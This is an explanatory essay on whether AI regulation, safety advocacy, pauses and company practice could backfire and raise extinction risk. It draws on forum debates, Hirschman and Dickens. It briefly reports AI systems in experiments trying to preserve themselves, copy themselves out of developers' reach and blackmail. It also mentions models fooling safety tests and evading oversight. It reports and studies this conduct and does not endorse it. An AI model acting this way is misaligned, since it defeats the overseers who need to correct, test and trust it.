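# Meta-alignment: whether AI safety policy, public discourse and company practice can undermine AI safety

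## What meta-alignment means and how a safety effort can backfire

Meta-alignment is an informal name for preventing the efforts surrounding AI alignment from undermining it. Those efforts include public argument about the dangers of AI, laws meant to contain those dangers, and the rules and structures that AI companies adopt. Any of these, however well meant, might make the world less safe. The strongest version of the concern is that a law meant to prevent human extinction could change developers' incentives in a way that makes extinction more likely.

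Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and the word also names the research field that works on this. Developers and users can want different things. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines alignment by the developer's intention, so by its definition a well-aligned chatbot refuses to help a customer build a biological weapon. Alignment is difficult because engineers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. They train it on very large numbers of examples, and it can develop tendencies that nobody chose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that in controlled experiments, systems have tried to preserve themselves, tried to copy themselves out of their developers' reach and resorted to blackmail.

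Extinction risk is the probability that AI causes the death of all humans. "Existential risk" is broader and also includes a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In the usual account, extinction follows a loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with little or no hope of regaining it. The systems would need both the ability to evade oversight and carry out long plans and a propensity to use that ability. Misalignment makes this outcome more likely. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Others are unpersuaded. The Conversation's *What is AI alignment?*, a sceptical introduction, traces the fear largely to the idea that an AI able to do anything a human can is close,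 and could then keep improving itself unaided. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and there are no past cases from which to calculate the probability.

Much of the argument about backfire also depends on race dynamics, the pressure on competing developers to cut safety work for fear of falling behind. If one company spends an extra six months testing a model and its rival does not, the rival may take its customers, and the extra testing then protects very few people.

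### The term and its two uses

This sense of "meta-alignment" goes back to a July 2023 comment on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the writing on AI risk. Replying to a post called *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, the commenter named three things that could "misalign" the alignment project. Public discourse might give the wrong idea to people who vote on policy or work in AI. Policy might create bad incentives, and so might AI companies' internal policies. The comment is only a few sentences long, and the commenter concedes that the point is probably obvious.

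In a later post on the same forum, Melvin Gode and Paul Londres gave the word a narrower meaning. They regard AI alignment as largely one part of a bigger problem, how to align the companies that build AI with humanity's long-term interests, and they use "meta-alignment" to mean tackling AI through those companies. They favour rewards over penalties, for example tax relief for people who invest in companies that meet a safety standard, or public contracts open only to such companies. Gode and Londres focus on aligning the companies, while the commenter was also worried about the attempts to align them. A tax break for any firm that claimed to be safe, with no auditor to check, would be a failure in both senses.

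Academics have rarely used the word "meta-alignment". *NPO* (2025), a technical paper on learning from human feedback, uses it in an unrelated sense, for whether a system's monitoring of itself matches what its operators expect. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) come closer to the idea, since they want to align AI and institutions together. Guest and colleagues discuss some of the same issues as the commenter without using the word. They list four ways in which technical work on alignment, or funding for it, could raise large-scale risks from AI. However, they are confident that governments and foundations can avoid or soften all four, and that such work is well worth supporting.

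### Backfire, uselessness and cost

A safety effort backfires if the probability of extinction with it (P₁) is higher than the probability would have been without it (P₀).

A safety effort that backfires is different from one that is useless or does too much harm elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of extinction from AI is 10 percent if a country passes no licensing law. If the country passes the law and the chance stays at 10 percent, the law is useless. If the chance falls to 8 percent but new medicines arrive years late, the law does harm, perhaps too much to justify it, but it has not backfired. It has backfired if the chance rises to 12 percent. Most efforts reduce risk in some ways and increase it in others, so whether they backfire depends on the net effect. If the law removes 3 percentage points of risk through inspections but adds 5 by driving research abroad, the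 chance rises to 12 percent. If driving research abroad adds only 1 point, the chance falls to 8 percent, and the move abroad is a side effect that offsets part of the benefit.

Critics of reform have long used all three complaints. Hirschman's lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), on arguments against social change since the French Revolution, called them perversity (the reform backfires, producing the opposite of its aim), futility (it changes nothing) and jeopardy (it endangers something of value that people have already won). Hirschman thought that people claimed perversity far more often than it occurred. He noted that compulsory seatbelts may cause some accidents by making some drivers careless, but are quite unlikely to increase total deaths. He had also studied a 1936 Colombian land law meant to turn tenants into owners. Most local accounts held that it had done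 the reverse, because landowners evicted their tenants when it passed. After going through the historical record, he concluded that the law had a variety of useful results and that its critics had defamed it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022), allows that evidence sometimes supports such claims but finds that they are often speculation.

Hirschman expected perverse effects to be rare because governments make policy repeatedly, in small steps, and can notice and correct a bad tendency. This applies only partly to AI, because legislators can amend a reporting rule after a bad year but not after human extinction. If a rule does its harm only once systems are very capable, there may also be little warning beforehand.

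### Routes to a worse outcome

Critics have proposed at least seven ways a safety effort could raise the risk, and a single law might raise it in several of these ways.

The most obvious way a safety effort can backfire is by diverting people from more useful work. Few people work on AI safety, so if a regulator demands proof on some minor point, a company's safety staff will spend months producing it while a more serious problem goes unexamined. The rule backfires only if the work it displaces would have reduced risk by more than the rule does. Diversion can also be useless without being harmful. Guest and colleagues point out that public money for alignment may replace work that companies would have paid for anyway.

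Rules and partial improvements can also shift incentives. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, another forum post, predicts that companies will pass off new and more dangerous models as slightly improved old ones to avoid the cost of re-certification, and compares this with Boeing's 737 MAX 8. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" in which some progress on alignment makes a system safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it. Society would be better off if the developer held it back, because society would bear much of the harm from an accident. They add that visible progress can give people a false sense of security, so they skip precautions they would otherwise have taken.

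Displacement occurs when a country restricts AI research and the researchers and investment move to other countries. The restriction backfires if the new hosts are less careful than the original country, because it then increases the risk. If they are equally careful, it only moves the risk, at some expense.

Concentration of power is harder to classify. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, warned that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power in unsustainable ways and might roll back the social gains of the Enlightenment. That is mostly a jeopardy claim, about the loss of a free society. It becomes a backfire claim if one adds, for instance, that the few licence-holders would be reckless or malicious. Guest and colleagues describe one version of this, which they call the "bad principal" problem, in which an AI system that faithfully obeys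 someone who wants to misuse it is more dangerous than one that obeys badly.

Alignment work can accelerate AI development because the same techniques often make a system both safer and more useful. A more useful system attracts buyers and investment and can speed up further research, so a piece of alignment work may improve capabilities more than safeguards. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI over the past decade and helped the three leading companies push ahead in the name of safety.

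Safety advocacy can also backfire through political reactions that advocates don't control. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* considers what would happen if campaigners convinced the US government that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous for private companies. The government might well slow AI down, but it would also have a strong reason to build the technology itself, and faster than its rivals. If people instead came to see the warnings as exaggerated, they could dismiss the risk, making later rules harder to pass.

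The last way a safety effort can backfire is through the AI models. Developers pretrain language models on an enormous body of text, which includes a lot of writing about AI that deceives or attacks people. According to the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment, a model can learn from such writing how an AI behaves, and then behave that way. If the hypothesis is correct, writing that warns about misaligned AI would make misalignment more likely.

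In all these cases something goes wrong with the effort or with people's response to it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that a safety measure can do harm even when it works as intended. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb but will not prevent the fall, so whoever hands it over is exchanging a few broken bones for a possible death. Their argument about AI has four premises:

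- A safety failure will occur. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for 10,000 or more deaths.)
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
- With safety measures in place, the expected level of power at the first failure is higher.
- If we expect an action to make things go worse, we should not take it.

The conclusion is that we should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and two fellow philosophers present this as a puzzle and sort the possible replies by the premise in dispute. An optimist denies that failure is certain. A mitigator denies that a later failure has to be worse, since people can prepare to limit the damage. A holist also considers what people might learn from the first failure or gain before it. Cappelen and colleagues doubt all three replies. Against the optimist, they argue that every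 safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that the last steps towards perfect safety are the hardest, whereas causing damage takes no precision.

This argument depends heavily on failure being certain. If safety work cut the chance of a failure from certainty to one half, it would lower the expected damage unless the delay made the failure more than twice as bad. Extinction would far exceed that threshold, since it is some 800,000 times worse than 10,000 deaths, counting only people now alive. A greater weakness in the analogy is that the climber's fall ends the climb, while a disaster that killed 10,000 people need not end the development of AI. If development went on, withholding the safety measures would have added an early disaster to the later one.

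### Why the counterfactual is hard to observe

To know whether an effort backfired, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. The second of these, the counterfactual, can't be observed. Suppose that in the five years after the invented licensing law passes, the risk rises from 10 to 12 percent. If more capable models would have raised the risk to 15 percent without the law, then the law helped, even though a critic will blame it for the increase.

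Researchers also can't measure the risk of extinction directly. A century without extinction is the most likely outcome whether the risk is 8 percent or 12 percent, so surviving it would give us almost no evidence about which figure was right. Researchers therefore use proxies, such as how much companies spend on safety, how soon they release a model, or how often a model misbehaves in a test, but they need a further argument to connect each proxy to extinction.

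Because no one can observe what would have happened otherwise, people can also choose whichever comparison suits their case. Some alignment researchers defended faster AI progress by arguing that it was better to use resources such as computing power early than to let them pile up and allow a sudden jump later, a buildup known as an overhang. Ngo objects that this argument is in a sense unfalsifiable, because "we can always construct counterfactuals which are worse than our current situation". Critics of faster progress can likewise always construct a better one. Ngo says he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, but he is confident that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals, a pattern he calls pessimization, cannot be trusted with great power.

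A reply to him, *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, gives more everyday explanations. Some listeners heard safety advocates call AI a huge threat and took in only that it was huge, and some businessmen used "AI safety" to raise money without caring about it. These explanations do not settle whether the advocates made things worse. A misunderstood warning still counts as backfire if the listeners would otherwise have left AI alone, but the businessmen's use of the term does not if they would have raised the same money under another slogan.

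The available kinds of evidence differ mostly in how they work out what would have happened without the safety effort. Some writers rely on reasoning alone, which can establish that a mechanism is coherent and what conditions it needs, but not how often those conditions hold. Game theorists make the conditions exact. From stated pay-offs, they can prove that a safety rule lowers safety over one range of values and raises it over another, but someone still has to find out which range real companies are in.

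Experimenters can compare what happens with and without an intervention. They can train one copy of a model on text about dangerous AI and another copy without it, or show a warning to a random half of a group of people. These comparisons provide the best available evidence of cause and effect. But they measure a model's answers to test questions or people's opinions shortly after reading a paragraph, which are far removed from how the most capable systems behave or how a legislature votes.

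The evidence on safety rules in other fields comes from decades of real accidents and deaths, and often from comparing places that adopted a rule with places that did not. But it is debatable how closely cars or power stations resemble AI. The history of the AI companies involves the right technology and people, but it happened only once, so there is no comparison case for testing a founder's claim that a less careful rival would have built the same system anyway. Many of the witnesses also have money or reputations at stake.

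## The argument that AI regulation can raise extinction risk, and the objections

In 2023 a LessWrong user called 1a3orn presented the argument as four short stories, in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*. Each story follows people living under an imaginary AI law that has made things worse. If heavy regulation passes, 1a3orn strongly expects the patterns behind more than one of the stories to appear, but does not expect all four stories to come true. They could not all do so, because in one the US government closes the large AI companies and in another it makes them far richer.

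1a3orn chose to write stories partly because LessWrong readers had seen many stories in which AI goes wrong but few in which AI policy goes wrong, and 1a3orn thought this left them too confident about policy. But a vivid story is not evidence that something will happen. To assess the stories as arguments, we have to state their premises and find where the law changes what someone is rewarded for.

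### Safety staff diverted to an outdated checklist

Alice works on the safety team of an AI company, which can't launch its new model until a federal agency approves a risk assessment. The model is slightly worse than the last version at recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings, which breaches the law's equity clauses. Alice thinks this fault hardly matters. She is worried that the model has dangerous abilities that the standard checks missed. Her manager tells her to work only on the approval or lose her job. Everyone involved knows that the rules are out of date, but nobody has begun to change them.

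The argument has four premises:

- A company cannot launch a model until a regulator approves it.
- The regulator's checklist covers the dangers that legislators had in mind when they wrote it, and it changes slowly.
- The company gives the compliance work to its existing safety staff.
- Those staff would otherwise have reduced the risk of extinction by more than the law does.

Under the first premise, the manager's incentive changes because the company loses sales each week it waits for approval. This gives the manager a reason to prefer a completed checklist to an open-ended search for dangers. To support the second premise, 1a3orn compares AI regulators with the ethics boards that approve research on human subjects, and adds that there are nearly as many theories of AI safety as theorists. Legislators are therefore likely to pick a wrong one. But this disagreement weakens the last premise,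 because Alice's theory about where the danger is could easily be wrong too.

Some details of the story also count against the last premise. Alice has already spent two months on her search and a colleague has spent one, and they have found nothing. Her manager's boss lost patience weeks ago. Without the law, the company might well have ended the search and launched the model. With the law, the model stays off the market while Alice works on the faces. The law backfires only if

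L > C + D

where L is the reduction in risk that the displaced safety work would have achieved, C is the reduction from complying with the checklist, and D is the reduction from the delay. If the company hires extra people to deal with the agency, L could be close to zero. D may also be larger than it looks. A commenter on *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* noted that compliance and audits would take resources away from capabilities work as well.

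The argument is logically valid, but all three quantities could plausibly be large or small. Researchers could learn a good deal about L by comparing the size of safety teams, and how they spent their time, before and after a law.

### Approval that favours large applicants

In the next story, the agency controls access to computing power. Barbara and Brian want to run a harmless experiment in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The agency has turned them down again without explanation, while approving large requests from the leading AI companies and from defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Barbara suspects that officials see those companies as national assets and wrote the rules to suit their requests. Brian protests that the agency exists to reduce extinction risk. She replies that a coalition whose members had incompatible goals created it,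 so it has procedures but no coherent purpose.

The law makes permission easy to get for organisations that apply often and have contacts in government, and hard for everyone else. A researcher who needs computing power then has a reason to join a large company, or to choose a project that fits the application form. 1a3orn compares this to an existing law, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which governs environmental review in the US. Its exemptions speed up oil and gas projects but leave out many similar renewable ones.

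The large companies would have had their computing power even without the law, though, so the agency has not made them more dangerous. The harm is the research that Barbara and Brian could not do, and it raises extinction risk only if that research matters more than whatever slight restraint the agency places on the large companies. For that to be true, independent researchers would have to be finding things that company researchers miss or have reasons not to publish, since the large companies also study interpretability.

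Exempting small safety experiments might reproduce the bias towards large applicants, a kind of problem 1a3orn asks readers to check for in any proposed fix. Officials would have to decide what counts as a safety experiment, and the companies with the best contacts would be well placed to have their own work classified that way. This makes the bias one of the harder parts of 1a3orn's case to rebut. Its effect on extinction risk is much less certain, and depends on how much of the important safety research happens outside large companies.

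### A near-ban that moves research abroad

In one scenario, a hit film in which an AI kills everyone on Earth within five seconds frightens the United States into passing a near-total AI ban. The government shuts down OpenAI and Anthropic and forbids anyone to connect more than a handful of H100s, a type of Nvidia chip used to train AI. China, India and several other countries keep developing AI. Some American researchers emigrate to India and Australia, which the US cannot pressure because it needs their help against China. Within one to four years the world is back where it started, but the research is more spread out and takes place in the countries least concerned about safety.

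The ban makes AI work worthless in the United States but leaves it valuable elsewhere, so people and money have a reason to move. Extinction risk then rises if developers abroad reach the pre-ban frontier fairly quickly and are less careful than the Americans were, and if the years in between do little for safety.

1a3orn supports the last of these premises by stipulating that nearly all the safety research done during the ban is useless, because the researchers could only study weak systems. If even part of that research carried over to stronger systems, or if governments used the time to negotiate, the delay would have a benefit to weigh against the harm of research moving abroad. The premise about carelessness also may not hold in every case, since it is not obvious why a researcher who moves from California to Australia would become more reckless. 1a3orn concedes that this exact scenario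 is not particularly likely, and its conclusion that the world ends up strictly worse off is the least well supported of the four stories' conclusions.

Opponents of much milder rules often also fear that a rival country will take the lead. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country can make itself secure by dismantling safety oversight in order to dominate AI. He argues that the security problems are real but that countries should respond with stronger regulation. The near-ban story gives little support to the case against mild rules, because closing an industry gives its researchers a strong reason to leave, while a test that delays a product by a few weeks may not.

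### Licences and monopoly profits

The last story takes place after a law has made it illegal to train a model with more than a certain amount of computation without a licence. The threshold is low enough to cover every useful open model, meaning one that anyone can download, run and modify. Customers have to buy access from the largest companies instead, and those companies' profits double. Three of them end up making more than half of the country's manufactured goods. They also hand out food, keep the peace and dictate policy to a failing government, while unemployed people watch robots build new factories.

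Once the law's licence removes cheap competition, each dollar spent on the most capable models earns more, so investors have a reason to spend more on them. The law also ends safety research that used open models to work out how to steer AI systems.

For this to raise extinction risk, the open models must have been real competitors, and the companies must spend the extra profit on faster development. The effect must also be larger than the benefits of having fewer developers. A company with no close rival can test for longer. One commenter on *Upcoming AI regulations* also argued that even a captured regulator would limit the number of companies building advanced AI. And an open model is hard to withdraw once thousands of people have copies. Economic reasoning alone isn't enough to determine which effect is larger.

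Even if the story is right, it does not end in extinction. The machines seem to do what their owners want, and the owners want most of the economy. If that outcome were permanent, it would count as an existential catastrophe. Otherwise, the story is a complaint about power, like Howard's. Another commenter under the *Unsafer world* post went further and argued that it was wrong to accept a nearly certain dystopia to avoid a speculative extinction. That position makes sense for someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely, but it does not show that licences make extinction more likely.

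### New models presented as minor updates

The prediction about evasion in *Upcoming AI regulations* holds only if the law makes approval hard to get for a new model and easy to get for an update, and the developer knows more than the regulator about how much has changed. The developer then gains by describing a major change as minor. It may also gain by adding new abilities to an old product one at a time, which could make a dangerous ability harder to notice.

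The post's example is the 737 MAX 8, which Boeing had certified as a version of a much older aircraft. Two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019. AI companies could be even more tempted to present a new system as a version of an old one, because further training can substantially change a model's behaviour without the physical changes an aircraft needs, and the company can keep the same name.

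One reader of the post asked whether it had mentioned any downside compared with no regulation. Without the law, the developer would have launched the new model with no certification. If a disguised model gets past the inspection, the law has failed to help, but it hasn't backfired. The prediction becomes a backfire argument only if the rule also leads companies to conceal what they would otherwise have disclosed, or leads customers to trust an approved model and drop their own precautions. Both are possible, but the post doesn't argue for either.

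### Tabarrok's case against relying on governments

1a3orn describes how particular laws could go wrong. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, argues more generally that governments have little reason to write good ones. Most of the harm from human extinction would fall outside any single country's borders and after the next election, so politicians gain little by preventing it. They gain more from military advantage and from favours to small, well-organised groups such as copyright holders. He cites public debt and climate change as other cases where governments have let foreigners or future generations bear the cost.

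Tabarrok's main historical example is nuclear technology. Governments regulated it strictly and cracked down on civilian uses, yet they raced each other to build nuclear weapons. He expects them to treat AI the same way, slowing private work while they develop AI for weapons, policing and propaganda. Government projects might also be less careful than private ones if the people running them knew or cared less about safety techniques.

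Tabarrok doubts that advocates can change this by persuading legislators. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Blumenthal quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Tabarrok's best case for AI safety lobbying is the environmental movement of the 1970s, which won extremely powerful laws. He thinks some of those laws, particularly the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), now hinder clean energy.

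Tabarrok accepts that AI companies also have bad incentives, but argues that this justifies government involvement only if governments can reliably improve those incentives. This is a fair requirement, but it does not show that regulation makes the danger from AI worse. A commenter under the post pointed out that governments can build military AI whether or not they regulate companies. The military argument therefore counts against regulation only if regulating companies would lead governments to build more military AI, or to build it less carefully.

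Another commenter, cousin_it, asked why anyone who distrusts governments for thinking short-term would trust companies that care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that companies take better account of the future because the value of an asset today reflects what it will earn later. A farmer about to retire will not exhaust the soil, because that would lower the farm's price, while a politician about to leave office has no such asset to sell. cousin_it objected that democracy would be pointless if politicians followed only their own interests, and that voters do care about what happens after a term ends.

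The farm example also leaves out harm to people outside the company, which is most of what matters here. Asset prices may correct a company's neglect of the future, but they do little to make it protect other people. A farmer looks after the soil because a buyer will pay for it, but nobody pays an AI company for the survival of people who are not its customers or shareholders. If the company destroys the world, its owners can lose no more than their investment and their own lives.

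### The comparison with flying

Aviation has several of these faults. Aircraft makers spend heavily on compliance, regulation favours large manufacturers, and the 737 MAX suggests that the regulator had grown too close to Boeing. Yet a commenter on *Upcoming AI regulations* argued that regulation has made air travel extremely safe overall. A reader objected to 1a3orn's post on the same grounds, saying that flying is probably safer than it would be without substantial regulation, even though some of the post's stories are partly true of aviation.

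The objection shows that we can't conclude the rules will make things worse just because they will have these faults. We also need to know what else the rules achieve. The objection leaves open whether AI regulation will work.

1a3orn replied that people disagree far more about what is safe in AI than in aviation. Some expect language models to level off and provide a harmless platform for research, while others expect them to kill everyone. A law passed during such a dispute might enforce the views of whoever happened to win the political struggle, fix in place ideas that everyone rejects two years later, or become a jumble that mainly serves established companies.

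This is a real difference, since people agree on what a plane crash is and investigators can trace its cause. Even so, the reply mostly gives reasons to expect useless rules rather than harmful ones. A rule based on a mistaken theory does harm only if it prevents something better. Without a law, companies would choose among the same disputed theories and would have a commercial reason to prefer those that are cheap to follow. Some rules also need much less agreement. People who disagree about whether a model is dangerous can still agree that its developer should publish its test results.

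### Whether unregulated development is more dangerous still

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, complained that Tabarrok had ignored the main argument for regulation. He wrote that supporters of regulation know it often misfires, but think we have to try because disaster is even more likely without it. He was thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what people can do.

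Richard Ngo replied that he had seen little writing by these supporters on how regulatory capture might increase the risk. He also distrusted arguments that something is terrible but necessary because the alternative is worse. He thought the laws that very worried people consider sufficient had a significant chance of causing an existential catastrophe, either through totalitarian government or because governments turn out to be worse at alignment than companies. He was not sure how large the chance was, but thought it might be enough to end the natural alliance between people who put the risk from AI at 10 percent and people who put it above 80 percent.

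The two groups could disagree about whether to support a law even if they agree about its effects. Suppose that a law would remove a quarter of the existing risk and add 5 percentage points of new risk from bad government. Someone who puts the existing risk at 80 percent would expect total risk to fall to 65 percent and should support the law, while someone who puts it at 10 percent would expect total risk to rise to 12.5 percent and should think that the law backfires. The break-even point is an existing risk of 20 percent.

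Ngo also quoted Scott Garrabrant, an alignment researcher, addressing people who think everything is doomed. Garrabrant argued that if they are right, we probably lose whatever they do, so our best hope is that they are wrong, and in that case we don't want them taking large risks on everyone's behalf. This is a good argument against desperate measures with little chance of success, but a weaker one against a law like the one in the calculation, which helps most when the pessimists are right.

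Kokotajlo answered that he had said regulation often goes badly, not that it is terrible, and that Ngo's rule would also forbid surgery on a patient who was likely to die without it. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but surgeons have records of how earlier patients fared, and nobody has such records for laws meant to prevent extinction. Kokotajlo, a leading supporter of regulation, largely agreed with the critics about its bias towards large applicants. He recalled telling Ngo that regulatory capture was the most likely outcome, and he said he left OpenAI partly because he was disillusioned with the policies then under discussion. He feared they would lead to a selective pause that exempted the big companies, which most needed to stop.

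Wei Dai, who has arguably lived under a totalitarian government and whose parents certainly did, thought that AGI itself would make totalitarianism more likely, and he supported a pause partly for that reason. If he is right, Ngo has to count the totalitarianism that regulation prevents as well as any that it causes.

Matthew Barnett, who put the risk at not much more than 10 percent, raised the different problem that people could die during a pause whom advanced AI would have saved. About 0.7 percent of people died each year before the pandemic. If advanced AI could have prevented those deaths, a one-year pause would have to reduce the risk by more than 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive. Barnett found it plausible that a pause could do this, though he was sceptical of the explanations he had heard. Kokotajlo expected a reduction of at least 10 points. They disagreed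 about whether a pause would be worth the deaths it might allow, but neither claimed that a one-year pause would make extinction more likely.

### Whether the stories only count against bad rules

A defender of regulation can accept all four stories and say that they describe badly written laws. Legislators could let an agency update the checklist, or set the licence threshold well above the size of useful open models. Kokotajlo opposed increasing AI regulation in general. His minimum proposal was that companies report the capabilities of their internal systems to the public and publish their reasons for believing that those systems have the intended goals. Such a law would involve no approval, rationing, licence or ban. Some safety staff would have to write the reports, but little else in the stories would apply.

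1a3orn answers that politics will almost certainly lead governments to misdirect the rules, and that comparing the stories with an ideal law is pointless because legislators will not pass one. This is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on a forecast about heavy regulation. California's SB 53 has nearly the opposite fault, because it demands too little. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies, but Alice's company would not have had to wait for approval under it. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), nothing in the law prevents a company from announcing that it does essentially nothing about the risks, or from dropping a commitment by publishing a new policy.

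Salib (2025), a law professor who is sceptical of AI regulation in general, thinks the search for a better law can go on too long. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* describes writers who agree that AI could kill thousands or millions of people and that governments need targeted rules to prevent this, but who oppose the targeted bills that legislators propose. The relevant comparison is between a bill and what would happen if it failed. Critics who instead compare every bill with an imaginary better one will reject them all, while supporters who compare every bill with catastrophe will accept them all, which is no better.

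*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid overregulation in the short term while building up their ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. This would make an outdated checklist less likely. But it assumes that the need will become clear while there is still time to act, and people who fear a sudden loss of control doubt that.

### How much light rules could help

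Most of these arguments are against heavy regulation. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Michael Dickens (2026) considers lighter rules from the point of view of someone who wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until developers can prove it safe. He expects light rules to do little directly. He thinks mandatory testing has only a small chance of catching a catastrophic problem, because an AI capable of killing everyone could also fool its tests. Tests that could force a developer to shut down a model would need a much stronger law than any legislators have passed.

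He thinks light rules are more valuable for what they make possible later. A government that wants to restrict dangerous AI must first know who can build it, so monitoring rules would help. If companies have to publish test results and the law protects whistleblowers, frightening behaviour is more likely to become public in time to prompt a stronger response. Requiring better security might stop rivals from stealing models and so reduce the pressure to race, although he doubts that a rule strict enough to work would still count as light.

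Most of the downsides he lists are trade-offs: campaigning for light rules takes time away from campaigning for strong ones, and slower progress delays the benefits of AI. He gives little weight to the complaint that laws get in the way of more sensible rules that companies would adopt voluntarily, because he finds the companies' track records unpromising.

Some of his other worries involve changed incentives, which could make a light rule backfire. Tests give developers a target, so a developer may train a model to pass without making it safer. If the law forces companies to follow their published safety frameworks, they may publish weak ones to avoid being bound. The second worry applies only to a company that would otherwise have made and kept a stronger promise. Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* notes that Anthropic supported a California safety bill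 on the grounds that it would formalise what it and other companies already did. If so, the bill would have diverted few staff but also changed little. However, in the formal model of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, weak rules reduce safety when they fall mainly on the businesses that adapt a general AI system to particular uses.

Dickens is most confident about export controls on AI chips, which he calls the closest thing to a free win. He dismisses as too clever the objection that they worsen the race by encouraging other countries to build their own chip industries, because making something harder does not usually make it easier. That is a sensible starting assumption, but it can't replace evidence about what those countries do. A commenter added that the controls make international cooperation harder, which is an awkward objection for Dickens because the ban he wants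 depends on such cooperation.

Dickens thinks that light rules are good and strong ones are much better, though he calls his arguments far from definitive. The greatest uncertainty is whether light rules lead to strong ones. Passing a modest law might make politicians more comfortable with a stricter one, or it might let them say that they have already dealt with the problem. Dickens found historical examples of light rules that led to strong ones and of light rules that did not. The most rigorous research he found was a 1983 review of experiments on whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The results were mixed, and sometimes people became less likely to agree. A modest law would backfire if it satisfied the public and so prevented a stricter law that would have worked, even if each of its provisions did some good.

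## The argument that pausing AI development would backfire, and the replies

A pause goes much further than the light rules Dickens considers. It would forbid developers to train models above some level of capability or computing power, for a fixed time or until they can show that going further is safe. In March 2023, 30,000 people, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause. The letter seemed unlikely to stop anyone, but it drew attention to slowing AI to reduce existential risk. *Debate series* announced a debate on the subject that September on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that shares many readers with LessWrong.

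All the participants thought AI was dangerous, according to *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander's summary of the debate. They disagreed about what a pause was, whether it was possible and whether it would make things better or worse. The organisers couldn't find anyone to defend the simple six-month pause the letter had asked for.

### Belrose's case

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that a pause would probably make a catastrophe more likely. Engineers make things safe by building them, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it, and she argued that alignment researchers need to do the same with AI models. A pause in 2023 would have confined them to models no stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and she thought developers could already align such models fairly well. She expected research to stall and mistaken theories to take hold because nobody could test them.

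Sudden progress would also prevent researchers from correcting their mistakes. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, they can use well-tested older models to help check the new one, but they may have no time to notice and fix a fault in a model far stronger than anything before it. Belrose thought that almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from such jumps, and that a pause could cause one by letting computing power build up unused.

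She also distinguished the pause that advocates want from the one governments would probably adopt. She expected only some Western countries to join. Illegal developers would rent computers abroad, the least cautious researchers would work for foreign companies, and other governments would invest heavily in the hope of overtaking the pausing countries. As those governments caught up, the pausing countries would come under pressure to end the pause all at once. A worldwide pause would avoid this, but she opposed that too, because a government strong enough to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny.

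Belrose's argument describes a more direct path to extinction than most of 1a3orn's stories do. However, two of the dangers it describes, a large jump in AI capabilities after the pause and foreign rivals gaining ground during it, cannot both be at their worst in the same pause. If only some countries pause, developers elsewhere keep making gradual progress, so the most capable AI in the world does not improve in one large jump. A large jump could follow a pause in every country, but then no foreign rival would have gained ground.

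Her conclusion also depends on optimism about alignment, since a pause would gain little if research is already going well. Training adjusts each connection inside a model in whichever direction most improves its performance. Belrose argued that a secret plan to kill people would be part of the computation that training adjusts, so training would tend to remove it. One commenter replied that researchers can't yet distinguish a model that would behave well anywhere from one that has learned to behave well only in training. David Manheim, a policy researcher who took part in the debate, later concluded that most of the disagreement about pausing came from differences in predictions like these, and very little from differences in values.

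### Whether alignment research needs the newest models

Belrose cited the history of the field. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory, argued on LessWrong and occasionally ran small experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a leading centre of theoretical work, later said that its efforts had failed. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic turned hard-to-control language models into usable assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

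This history supports her less clearly than it first appears to. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind demonstrated RLHF on Atari games and simulated robots in 2017, three years before GPT-3, although its importance only became clear once they had capable language models to use it on. Researchers before 2020 also had no general models, whereas a pause in 2023 would have left them with GPT-4. Manheim said that a moratorium would not stop academic research on existing models.

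However, researchers have found some of the most worrying behaviour, such as blackmail in controlled experiments, in models released after GPT-4. If development had stopped at GPT-4, they might have waited years to see it. A pause today would hinder their work less than the one Belrose argued against, because they now have much stronger models than they had in 2023.

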